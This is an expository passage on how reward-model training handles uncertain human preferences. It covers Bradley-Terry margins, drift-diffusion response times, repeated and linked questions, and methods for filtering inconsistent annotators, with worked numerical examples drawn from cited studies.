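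Low weights help in the first group, but the laypeople's 90 answers still count as 18 full ones, and the mistakes among them shrink the gap. The last row uses the formula from the forest example, with the predicted probability of A in place of F. This formula allows for laypeople being wrong 40% of the time when the difference is large, so its result is close to the engineers' gap. It depends on the laypeople's reported certainty being accurate. If people who report 60% are right only half the time, their answers should have no influence, but the formula would still give them some.

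Even an accurate certainty rating doesn't show how much better one option is than the other. A respondent might be 60% sure that repairing the boiler is better by 1, and think there is a 40% chance that replacing it is better by 5. On average, replacement is then better by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4. A rule that uses only the 60% cannot recover this average difference.

### Asking about the size of a preference

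Some developers do collect information about the size of a preference. They can use it to set a *margin*, a number m that the reward gap g should exceed. The penalty becomes −log σ(g − m), which is the Rao-Kupper penalty for choosing A with a threshold that varies from answer to answer. A larger margin therefore pushes the rewards apart more strongly. According to *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), the developers of Llama 2 derived margins from annotators' ratings of how much better one response was. The margins made their reward model for helpfulness more accurate, especially on pairs whose responses were easier to tell apart.

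If a developer sets margins from a rating scale that has one category for "negligibly better" and "unsure", both answers get a margin of zero, which leaves the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty. A guess then pushes the rewards apart as strongly as any other answer without a margin. Answers from people who found the responses nearly equal need a soft label close to one half, and answers from people who could not judge need a low weight. The developer can't treat either group correctly because the shared category doesn't show which group an answer came from.

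The strength of a preference, m, can also be used as a weight that multiplies the ordinary penalty. This removes answers with a strength of zero. But it also gives a low weight to confident reports that two responses are close. The few mistaken choices on such pairs would have kept the gap between their learned rewards small, and weighting by m reduces their influence.

Respondents use numerical scales differently when they rate the strength of a preference, just as they do when they rate certainty. Chittepu and colleagues avoid this problem by asking which of two preferences is stronger. If someone prefers A to B more strongly than C to D, the current reward gap between C and D becomes the margin for A over B. The two pairs can come from different prompts, so these answers also link the reward gaps for boiler advice to those for soup recipes, which ordinary comparisons don't do.

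They tested the idea with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had scored the responses. They treated a preference as stronger when the gap between the two responses' scores was larger. The table gives results for a three-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is the share of held-out preferences predicted correctly, and the win rate is against a model trained with ordinary DPO, as judged by a larger reward model.

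| Training method | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | – |
| Score difference as margin | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Score difference as weight | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, random pairs | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| Compared preferences, each against two weaker ones | 80.0% | 57.8% |

Margins and weights predicted preferences about equally well, but margins produced a better chatbot. *HelpSteer2-Preference* had found that weights worked better, so the evidence is mixed. In the last row, every preference appears equally often as the stronger one, which raised accuracy on weak preferences but lowered it on strong ones. Random pairing includes strong preferences more often and led to better responses despite the lower accuracy.

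When GPT-4.1-mini made the comparisons for 5,000 preferences, random pairing had a win rate of 62.2%, against 56.9% for margins based on scores. Neither experiment had people compare preferences, so it is unknown whether people would make these comparisons more consistently than they give ratings. The method also discards ties between preferences and starts from pairs where the respondent already prefers one option.

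The diner doesn't have such a preference, but could still say that choosing the wrong dish would matter a great deal and that they have no idea which dish is wrong. The shopper with the milk would say that a wrong choice hardly matters. Both may say they are 50% sure, so asking "How much would it matter if you were wrong?" alongside "How sure are you?" would distinguish them. The developer would have to ask a second extra question for every comparison.

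## Using response time as evidence of doubt

Asking people how sure they are adds a question to every comparison, but researchers can record how long people take to answer without giving them extra work. Psychologists have known for decades that people are slow to decide between similar options. They take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close, and longer to choose between two colours they like almost equally. If weak preferences produce slow answers, researchers could use response times to estimate how large the gap in reward between two options should be.

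### How evidence builds up to a choice

The standard account of this pattern is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. It assumes that a respondent comparing A with B gathers evidence moment by moment, for instance by noticing a detail or recalling an experience. The evidence is a running total that behaves as follows:

1. The total starts at zero.
2. In each short interval dt, it changes by v·dt plus a random amount with mean zero and variance dt. The drift v is the utility difference, u(A) − u(B).
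3. The respondent chooses A when the total reaches a boundary at +a, and B when it reaches −a. A more cautious respondent has a higher a.
4. The response time is the time taken to reach a boundary, plus a *non-decision time* for reading the question and pressing the button.

The probability of choosing A and the mean decision time are

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2·a·v))

mean time = (a/v)·tanh(a·v)

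The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with 2a in place of β, so more caution makes answers more reliable. The second comes from equating two expressions for the average total at the moment of decision. The total rises by v per unit of time on average, so one expression is v times the mean time. The other is a·P(A) − a·P(B), which equals a·tanh(a·v). When v is zero, the mean time is a².

Now take two respondents who both choose A 73% of the time:

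| Respondent | v | a | Chooses A | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger preference, less cautious | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Weaker preference, more cautious | 0.25 | 2 | 73% | 3.70 |

We need their response times as well as their choices to tell which of them has the stronger preference. If we count A as +1 and B as −1, the average answer is 0.46 for both. Dividing this by the mean response time gives v/a, which is 0.5 for the first respondent and 0.125 for the second. The log-odds of choosing A equal 2·a·v, which is 1 for both. Multiplying v/a by 2·a·v and halving the result gives v², so v is 0.5 for the first respondent and 0.25 for the second.

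### Preferences without a noise model

These formulas depend on a detailed theory of how people decide. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) makes much weaker assumptions. It uses a random utility model in which the momentary difference in utility between A and B can follow almost any distribution with mean u(A) − u(B). Under this model, even unlimited data on choices cannot show which option has the higher utility.

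In their example, someone whose attitude to risk fluctuates chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. This person takes the sure payment 60% of the time. On those occasions it is better by at most 0.83 units of utility, but on the others the lottery is better by up to 2.31, so the lottery is better on average, by 0.05. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise, as the Bradley-Terry model does, would conclude that the person prefers the sure payment.

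Response times help if people answer faster when the momentary difference is larger, in either direction. The analyst doesn't need to know how much faster. Let p be the share of answers for A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of the A answers and B answers that arrive by time t. The theorem says that A has at least as high a utility as B, whatever the shape of the noise, if

F_B(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) · F_A(t) for every t

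Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives a simpler reading: at every moment, at least as many A answers as B answers have come in. Suppose two surveys each collect 400 answers:

| Answers received within | First survey, A / B | Second survey, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 60 / 20 | 10 / 70 |
| 5 seconds | 150 / 90 | 120 / 110 |
| Any time | 240 / 160 | 240 / 160 |

If A also leads at all the times in between, the first survey reveals a preference for A. An advantage of any given size or more is then at least as common for A as for B, so the average difference can't favour B. The second survey has the same final totals but doesn't reveal a preference for A, because its many quick B answers suggest that B is sometimes better by a lot, which could outweigh A's more frequent but smaller advantages.

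The test is inconclusive in the lottery example. The fastest answers are all for the lottery, but most answers are for the sure payment, so neither option leads at every response time. The test avoids the analyst's mistake but doesn't identify the preferred option.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove that the test always gives the correct answer when the noise is symmetric or when people's choices and response times follow the drift-diffusion model. Someone who trusts the Bradley-Terry model therefore loses nothing by using the test, but learns nothing new about which option is better.

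The theorem requires the noise to average zero, so it doesn't apply to the film respondents, whose prior guess biased their estimates toward thrillers. If their response times depended on these estimates, the test would confirm the wrong preference.

A second theorem applies when the noise is symmetric but may be larger for some pairs than for others. Suppose 80% of answers favour A over C and 70% favour B over C. This doesn't show that A is better than B, because people may find A and C easier to compare. Symmetry implies that the momentary difference exceeds twice its average as often as it falls below zero. For A against C, that is 20% of all answers, or the fastest quarter of the A answers. For B against C, it is 30%, or the fastest 43% of the B answers. If the fastest quarter of the A answers took up to 3 seconds and the fastest 43% of the B answers took up to 2, B has the larger advantage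 over C and so is better than A. This inference doesn't require anyone to compare A with B, but it does require the link between difference and speed to be the same for both pairs.

### How much a timed answer adds

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used the drift-diffusion model in an algorithm for finding a person's favourite option through a series of questions within a time limit. For each question, the algorithm divides the average answer by the average decision time, as in the v/a calculation above. It then fits a linear regression to these ratios, treating an option's utility as a weighted sum of its features.

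Their formulas show when times are worth having. With a known boundary of 1, this is how many untimed answers to one question would estimate the utility difference as precisely as 100 timed ones:

| Utility difference | Chooses the better option | Mean decision time | Untimed answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62% | 0.98 | 104 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 181 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | about 680 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | about 3,400 |

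Response times help most when almost everyone gives the same answer, because the choices alone then barely distinguish a utility difference of 2 from one of 3. They add very little when choices are nearly evenly split, which is when respondents are most likely to be in doubt.

Li and colleagues tested the algorithm with three datasets of real choices and response times. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant and then simulated that person's answers to new questions. Using response times reduced errors in all three datasets, even when the algorithm didn't subtract the non-decision time. But the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so the tests don't show how well the algorithm would work for people whose behavior departs from the model.

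This method needs several answers to each question, whereas data for reward models usually contain only one. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) adapts it to work with one answer per question. When the boundary is 1, the average answer y equals the reward gap g times the mean time t. A developer could train one network to predict t and then fit g by minimising (y − g·t)², but any error in t would cause an error in the fitted gap. If the true gap is 1 and the predicted time is 10% too long, the fitted gap is 0.91.

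Their alternative uses the recorded time T and a rough first estimate of the gap, g₀, which could come from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit:

penalty = (y − (T − t)·g₀ − g·t)²

If g₀ is correct, t cancels out at the true gap, so an error in t does not affect the fitted gap. If g₀ is 1.2 and t is again 10% too long, the fitted gap is 1.02. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the errors in g₀ and t, so it is small when both are small.

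Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the choice-only method's error grows exponentially with the size of the true rewards, while their method's error grows only polynomially. Their method also did better in their experiments, including one with images from the Pick-a-Pic dataset, but all the response times were simulated. For the images, an existing reward model supplied the "true" rewards, and a drift-diffusion process generated both the choices and the times.

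### Tests with real response times

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make a weaker assumption. Their method uses only the order of response times within a group of similar answers, such as those from one annotator. It ranks the comparisons in a group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster ones larger gaps. Suppose an annotator answers one question quickly and another slowly, and the model's gaps in favour of the chosen responses are g₁ and g₂. The probability that training tries to raise is

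exp(g₁) / (exp(g₁) + exp(g₂) + 1) × exp(g₂) / (exp(g₂) + 1)

The formula applies Luce's rule twice, first to pick the strongest preference and then the next strongest. The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero. This comparison always comes last, which pushes both gaps above zero. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

In simulations where some groups answered much faster than others, ResponseRank matched the Bradley-Terry model's results with 61% to 83% of the data. Another method, which assumed one fixed link between response time and utility, did worse than ignoring response times.

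The method was much less successful with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot responses. Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals of preference strength: response time, the annotator's own rating of the preference as slight or clear, and agreement among each pair's annotators. On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, agreement raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley-Terry model. The annotators' own ratings raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). Response time did worse than these ratings, and the researchers concluded that it was not a useful signal in this dataset.

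This is the most direct evidence on whether a developer should time respondents or ask them, and it slightly favours asking. But the annotators rated how strong their preference was, not how sure they were. The timing data were also poor, because the recorded time may have included rating strength, judging separate qualities and writing justifications. A simpler task might give a different result.

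Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, report a better outcome with real response times. They trained a small language model, GPT-2, to predict a person's next choice from a few of their earlier ones. The real data came from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, where picking a pair meant getting one of its two foods at random. For this data, the model saw 16 earlier choices. The table shows the model's accuracy for people like those in the training data and for new kinds of people.

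| Data | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, similar people | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated, new people | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Real, similar people | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Real, new people | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The gain for new people was 7.4 points with real response times and 18.1 points with simulated ones. With only four earlier choices, the gain was 2.4 points.

Sun and colleagues argue that adapting to new people from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, but their proof covers only a simplified one-layer transformer. Under their own assumptions, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model fit to enough of a new person's choices would recover that person's preferences.

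The food task also suits response times unusually well. Participants could take in the options quickly and had already rated every food, so most of the recorded time could go into deciding. Someone comparing two long answers about a boiler would also need time to read them.

### Slow readers, cautious people and careless clicks

The first problem with long texts is that response times include reading time. Suppose the two respondents in the earlier example take 0.92 and 3.70 seconds to decide, but their reading times vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. After 400 answers from each, the difference between their average times would be only about two standard errors. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat non-decision time as constant for images, but that it may depend on the text in language tasks. Subtracting a reading-time estimate based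 on length would help, although a short technical passage can take longer to read than a long chatty one. On MultiPref, the response-time version of ResponseRank performed poorly even though it took text length into account.

People also differ in caution. With a utility difference of 0.5, someone with a boundary of 1 takes 0.92 seconds on average and someone with a boundary of 2 takes 3.05. A developer who compared their times directly would think the second person had a weaker preference. Comparing each response time only with the same person's other times fixes this, as long as that person's caution stays the same. But people may well take more care when a mistake would be serious. A respondent who worries about wasting someone's money could answer the boiler question slowly despite having a clear preference.

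Careless answers cause the opposite error. Suppose a respondent with the same utility difference of 0.5 barely looks at the options and has a boundary of 0.1. They choose the better option only 52.5% of the time and decide almost immediately. The ratio of average answer to mean time estimates v/a, which is 5 for this respondent and 0.5 for a careful one with a boundary of 1. The log-odds of their choices are 0.1 and 1, respectively. The careless respondent's preference therefore looks ten times stronger than the careful one's when estimated from the ratio, but ten times weaker when estimated from choices alone. Combining the ratio with the log-odds recovers the right value for both, but requires many answers from each person.

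With one answer per question, a quick guess looks like a strong preference, and ResponseRank would put it at the top of the annotator's ranking. Habitual answers can also pass the test of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues. If a passer-by always hears draft A first and tends to say "the first one" at once, A will lead at every moment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers' attention varies and suggest using eye-tracking to filter out unreliable times, which would make the data cost much more to collect.

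### Does a slow answer mean a near-tie?

Even if a developer could measure decision times perfectly and screen out careless answers, a slow answer could come from someone who finds the options nearly equal or from someone who can't tell which option is better, even though one is much better.

The drift-diffusion model doesn't separate these cases, because it fixes the noise in the evidence at 1. Consider a layperson for whom one piece of boiler advice is better by 2, but whose evidence has a standard deviation of 4 and whose boundary is also 4. Dividing all three by 4 gives a drift of 0.5, noise of 1 and a boundary of 1, so this person's choices and response times will follow the same pattern as those of someone with clearer evidence and a utility difference of only 0.5. Response times can separate caution from drift, but the drift still mixes how much better an option is with how clear the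 respondent's evidence is.

In the extreme case, the diner with the foreign menu gets no evidence about which dish contains prawns, so the drift is zero, as it is for the shopper with two identical cartons of milk. If the two are equally cautious, the model predicts that both will choose each option half the time, with the same mean response time.

In practice they might not be equally cautious, but this doesn't give a reliable way to tell them apart. Each kind of unsure respondent has plausible reasons to be slow and plausible reasons to be fast:

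| Respondent | A reason to be slow | A reason to be fast |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper with identical milk | Looks for a difference between the cartons | Knows that the choice doesn't matter |
| Diner who can't read the menu | Searches for a familiar word because a mistake is dangerous | Sees that more staring won't help |
| Person choosing between a parent and music school | Weighs both without reaching a verdict | Has given up and follows a habit |
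| Passer-by asked about drainage | Tries to form an opinion on the spot | Says the first thing that comes to mind |

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a theory of efficient decision-making by Fudenberg and co-workers (2018), in which people are unsure of their utilities and gathering evidence takes effort. Such people should need less evidence to decide as time passes, because if they are still undecided after a long time, the options are probably close and more thought has little value. That reasoning suits the shopper, but it would mislead a diner who treated a lack of evidence as a sign that the dishes were equally safe.

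The four reward-learning studies were not designed to test whether slow responses distinguish a near-tie from value uncertainty or indecision. Duffy and Smith's participants were slow when they chose the coin flip, but most of those choices involved lines of similar length, so they provide little evidence about response times when people can't see a large difference.

Stated certainty is more direct evidence of doubt than response time, since a diner who answers in two seconds and one who takes two minutes can both report being 50% sure. A developer with both measures could catch some errors that either alone would miss. A fast answer may reflect a strong preference if the respondent reports being sure, but if they report 50%, it is probably a guess, and the model should not infer a large reward gap from its speed.

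## What repeated and linked questions reveal

Stated certainty and response time both add information to a single comparison. A developer can also ask further questions about the same options. If a respondent values two options equally, a small advantage to one settles the choice. But someone torn between an ageing parent and a music school remains just as undecided when the school offers a modest bursary.

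### Adding a third option

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, turn this difference into a test. Their example has three options, x, y and z. Here x could be looking after the parent, y the music school with a bursary, and z the same school without one. Suppose one person faces each choice many times:

| Options on offer | What the person chooses |
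|---|---|
| x and y | Each half the time |
| x and z | Each half the time |
| y and z | Always y |
| x, y and z | x half the time, y half the time, never z |

If the person varied their answers only between equally good options, x would be as good as y and as good as z, so y and z would be equally good. Yet the person never chooses z over y. Ok and Tserenjigmid find it more reasonable to conclude that the person is undecided between x and y and between x and z, but sure that y is better than z.

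They define two tests. Choices pass the indifference test if there is a complete ranking, with ties allowed, such that the person sometimes chooses each option that is among the best on offer and never chooses any other. The second test lets the ranking leave some pairs unordered, and the person sometimes chooses each option that nothing on offer beats. The example passes the second test with a ranking that puts y above z and leaves x unranked against both.

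If a ranking can leave some pairs of options unranked, a tie needs its own definition. Ok and Tserenjigmid count two options as tied only if the person treats them alike when comparing them with every other option. For example, a person would choose either of two identical cartons of milk over a leaking one, and would choose a fresher carton over either. In the example of the parent and the school with the bursary, x and y are not tied, because the parent always chooses y over z but does not always choose x over z.

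Both tests consider only whether a probability is zero, which limits their use. Any rule that gives every option a positive probability, as Bradley-Terry does, passes the indifference test trivially. A person who chooses x over y 99% of the time also passes, although a firm preference with occasional mistakes seems more likely. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore treat passing as necessary for indifference but not as proof of it. The problem is worse in real data, where two accidental clicks on z, one when choosing from y and z and one when choosing from all three options, could make the example pass.

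A developer can allow for slips by asking the same three questions many times. Suppose each pair gets 100 answers, with y beating z 95 times and the other two pairs splitting evenly. In the Bradley-Terry model, the two even splits imply that all three utilities are equal, so y should beat z only half the time. The best fit is a compromise, with utilities of about 0.66 for y, 0 for x and −0.66 for z. It predicts that the person chooses the school with the bursary over the parent 66% of the time, and the parent over the school without the bursary equally often. The even splits contradict both predictions, and the misfit is detectable only because the questions share options.

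The pattern is stronger evidence against indifference than it is for indecision. Suppose x and z are the two specials on the menu that the diner can't read, and y is z with a small discount. The diner guesses between x and z and between x and y, but always chooses y over z. Ok and Tserenjigmid write that people may find options hard to compare because they lack information about the options or about their own tastes, so their term "indecisiveness" includes value uncertainty.

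Thurstone's general formula can also come very close to this pattern. Suppose all three options have a spread of 3, y is better than z by 0.3, and x lies midway between them. If the fluctuations of y and z have a correlation of 0.999, y beats z 99% of the time. If x fluctuates independently of both, it beats each of them within two percentage points of half the time. A developer would have to supply the missing information and ask again to tell the diner apart from the person with the free year, since the information should settle only the diner's choice.

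### Letting people choose several options

People forced to pick one option can't report a tie. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) offered 138 participants 50 menus and let them choose as many options as they liked from each. Each menu had two to four options from a set of six, and every option was a pair of £10 gift cards.

At the end, the computer drew one menu for payment. Participants who had chosen everything on it received a random option. Those who had chosen only some options picked again, and lost part of their cash if the new pick was not among their earlier ones. Participants with a favourite therefore had a reason not to choose everything, while indifferent participants lost nothing by choosing everything.

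Participants chose both options in 16% of the two-option menus. To test whether such answers behaved like ties, Gerasimou counted the fewest choices that had to be deleted for each participant so that a single ranking, with ties allowed, explained the rest. For 100 participants, deleting 15 or fewer of the 50 choices was enough. None of 10,000 simulated participants choosing at random needed fewer than 25 deletions. Of these 100 people, 83% had at least one tie in their best-fitting ranking, and they typically had more than three.

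Exact ties therefore seem common for ordinary goods, although the usual random utility models give them probability zero. The linked menus also help test whether "both" means indifference. No complete ranking fits someone who chose both of x and y, both of x and z, but only y from y and z. But a limit of 15 deletions allows quite a few such violations, so some apparent ties may be indecision. An undecided person might also welcome having the computer choose.

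### Changing an answer on purpose

*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) found that people often change their answers to a repeated question, even when they know it is the same question. This complicates the use of repetition as a simpler check, which relies on a person with a stable preference giving the same answer each time.

The 80 participants chose between lotteries that paid tokens according to the roll of a four-sided die. In one hard question, the first lottery paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal chance, and the second paid 32, 45, 45 or 56. In the first part of the experiment, questions were repeated after a gap, without warning. In a later part, each question appeared three times in a row, which the researchers announced beforehand. They paid participants for one randomly drawn round, at 20 tokens to the dollar.

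When repeats were spaced apart, 90% of participants changed their answer to at least one question, and 71% did so when repeats were announced. Almost all the changes were on the four hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. When participants could pay one token to let the computer flip a coin, 29% did so at least once.

Of the 52 people who changed answers in the announced repeats and whose explanations two coders classified alike, 41 said they had varied their answers deliberately, usually mentioning hedging or diversification. Only one cited indifference. The response times are also consistent with planned answers, since the median answer to a hard question took 7 seconds the first time and 2 seconds on each repeat.

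Someone might plan to give different answers in order to get a mixture of the options. Only one round counted, so choosing A twice and B once gave a two-thirds chance of receiving A. Agranov and Ortoleva explain the appeal of such a mixture with a model of a cautious person who has several ways of valuing an option and goes by the lowest value. In a simplified version, one valuation gives A 10 and B 0, while the other gives A 0 and B 10. Either option alone has a worst value of 0, but a coin flip between them is worth 5 on both valuations, so the cautious person prefers the coin flip.

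Someone who deliberately chooses A twice and B once has made no mistake, which undermines the reading of the random term as error. The Bradley-Terry model fits a gap of log(2/1) = 0.69 between A and B, but this number describes the mixture the person wanted, and asking again would only reproduce it. The answers also aren't independent. If someone chose A with probability two-thirds each time, independently of earlier answers, exactly one of three answers would be B 44% of the time, whereas someone following a plan can give exactly one B every time.

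The usual measure of closeness also predicted the changes poorly. In one easy question, participants chose between a lottery that paid 17 or 18 tokens and a certain 17 tokens. The average payoffs differed by half a token, yet at most 6% of participants ever changed their answer. Changes were common on hard questions whose average payoffs differed by more than 5 tokens. After Agranov and Ortoleva controlled for the type of question, estimated differences in expected utility explained little of the remaining variation.

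The researchers acknowledge that their test assumes utilities stay stable across consecutive questions. A random utility model could explain why answers varied across the announced repeats if people drew new utilities for each question, but changes in utility are usually attributed to mood or information, which should hardly vary within seconds. Announcing three repeats might also have suggested to some participants that the researchers expected varied answers.

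Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the experiment while recording mouse movements. With spaced repeats, 84% of participants changed answers, compared with 65% with announced ones. In the announced repeats, the path of the mouse became much more direct after the first answer, which suggests that participants were carrying out a plan. With spaced repeats, the path stayed about equally curved, and 24% of participants changed their answer even on questions where one lottery was better whatever their attitude to risk, so ordinary mistakes probably explain some of the variation.

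Agranov and Ortoleva found similar behaviour on a question of fairness, which, like a comparison of chatbot responses, involves no lottery to hedge. In it, 57 people chose between $13 for each of three people and a split of $17 for themselves, $27 for a second person and $1 for a third. Over three announced repeats, 42% gave different answers. Developers who use repeats to test annotators would do better to space them out and not announce them.

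### Tests for answers without an opinion

People who hedge between two options have at least considered them. The passer-by whom a pollster asks about drainage has not. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the study of such non-attitudes to Converse (1964), who found that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave essentially random answers. They sort annotators' responses into four types:

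| Type | Where the answer comes from | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | Exclude it or give it little weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misunderstands the task or doesn't read the response | Fix the task or screen annotators |
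| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, perhaps an unsettled one | Use it for training |

Four consistency tests help distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences. An annotator can answer the same question at two times, with different wording, or with the options in a different order. An annotator can also answer different questions about the same value, such as privacy. Inconsistency over time suggests a non-attitude, and sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference.

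For pairwise questions, the expected rate of agreement between two answers shows what the tests can detect:

| Respondent | Same order both times | Order swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A 95% of the time | 90% | 90% |
| Chooses A 73% of the time | 61% | 61% |
| Guesses afresh, or is indifferent and picks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% |

Repeating a question with the options swapped reveals respondents who always pick the first option. They would look perfectly reliable if the question were repeated exactly. Neither test distinguishes guessing from real indifference. Consistency tests also miss differences in how people understand the question. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may answer consistently while judging different things. Detecting this requires interviews or statistical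 comparisons between groups.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a noise model with more parameters, such as one that gives each annotator a constant error rate, might fit the inconsistencies, but they argue that the four types need different treatment. They concede that, in the case of constructed preferences, some varying answers are real but weak preferences. One annotator, for example, gave a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply could reasonably seem balanced or evasive, and a random utility model can represent a person who wavers between those views.

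### Inconsistency in two sets of ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues first searched PRISM for annotators who had rated nearly identical prompts more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The chatbot's responses were identical in only 65 of these 136 pairs, so many were not true repeats. In 44 of those 65, the same model had also produced both responses, and the researchers sorted these by hand. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, including the greeting that one annotator scored at 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 were constructed preferences, 4 were artifacts and one was a genuine but unsettled preference. In one artifact, the chatbot had only repeated the user's prompt, and the annotator scored it 47 one time and 1 the other.

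The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the inconsistent cases, but this figure can't be used to estimate their share of all annotations. The sorting also relied on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but their criteria largely determined this result. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference may produce identical ratings.

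In PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful prompts were. None of them rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared ratings on seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words, but an annotator's two ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. In the other four pairs, one prompt seemed clearly more harmful, but annotators rated the other at least 15 points higher 7.9% of the time.

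These figures depend on one researcher's view of which prompts were equivalent. Annotators gave one reactor prompt an average of 80 points and the other 65. They may have reacted to superficial wording, as Ghafouri and colleagues conclude, or seen a difference that the researcher considered unimportant.

### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of the majority harm labels in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the annotators also gave mean ratings 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues report this difference as the shift caused by filtering, but if the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

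For the labels, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of consistent annotators gave a different label for 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent annotators did so for 11. Removing either half of the annotators therefore changes some labels, but the analysis doesn't compare this with removing half at random. The changes show that the labels are sensitive to filtering, but showing that the new labels are more accurate would require an independent standard of harm.

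The measure of inconsistency is also questionable because it doesn't use repeated answers. It divides the variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected for random sets of the same person's ratings. An annotator who rates every prompt about animal cruelty 90 and every prompt about privacy 10 gets a ratio of zero, which counts as perfectly consistent. If each theme has equal numbers of mild and severe prompts, an annotator who rates mild prompts 20 and severe ones 80 in every theme gets a ratio of about 1. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, even though the annotator might repeat every rating exactly.

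Age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in this ratio. So, at least by this measure, a developer couldn't remove the inconsistency by recruiting different kinds of people.

### The cost of repeats and the loss of honest doubt

Repeating a few items adds little to the cost of annotation. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. A 5% repeat rate adds $250 to the $5,000 cost of 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each. Adding reworded versions brings the extra cost to 15–25%. A full study, which asks 20% to 30% of the items again after a week or two and includes interviews, roughly doubles the bill.

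A test with few repeated questions can identify only extreme cases. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per annotator. If 20 pairwise questions are repeated, someone who chooses the better option 73% of the time would give the same answer to about 12 of them. Someone who guesses every time has a 25% chance of matching at least that many. A cut-off strict enough to exclude most guessers would therefore also exclude many people with mild but real preferences.

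Deleting individual answers that change when a question is repeated causes a different problem. Suppose two groups each choose A 72.5% of the time. In the first, half the people can judge the question and choose A 95% of the time, while the other half guess. In the second, everyone has the same mild preference for A. The developer asks everyone twice and keeps only matching answers.

| | Half can judge, half guess | Everyone mildly prefers A |
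|---|---|---|
| Answers that match | 70% | 60% |
| Gap fitted to all answers | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Gap fitted to matching answers only | 1.52 | 1.94 |
| Correct gap | 2.94 | 0.97 |

Filtering moves the first estimate towards the correct gap and doubles the second, which was already correct. Modelling both answers would use the repeats better, because the two groups differ in how often their answers match. The developer would still need an assumption about how people differ, because a group in which about three-quarters of people choose A 85% of the time and the rest choose it 32% of the time would also give matching answers to 70% of questions.

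The four types don't include a separate one for a layperson who cares which boiler advice is right but can't tell. That person's answers would probably vary like those of someone with no opinion, and the proposed treatment would exclude them. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that filtering may discard valid signal along with noise, and recommend offering an option such as "unsure" or "cannot judge" without penalising annotators who choose it. If a developer rewards consistency instead, the layperson can pass the test by always choosing the longer response.
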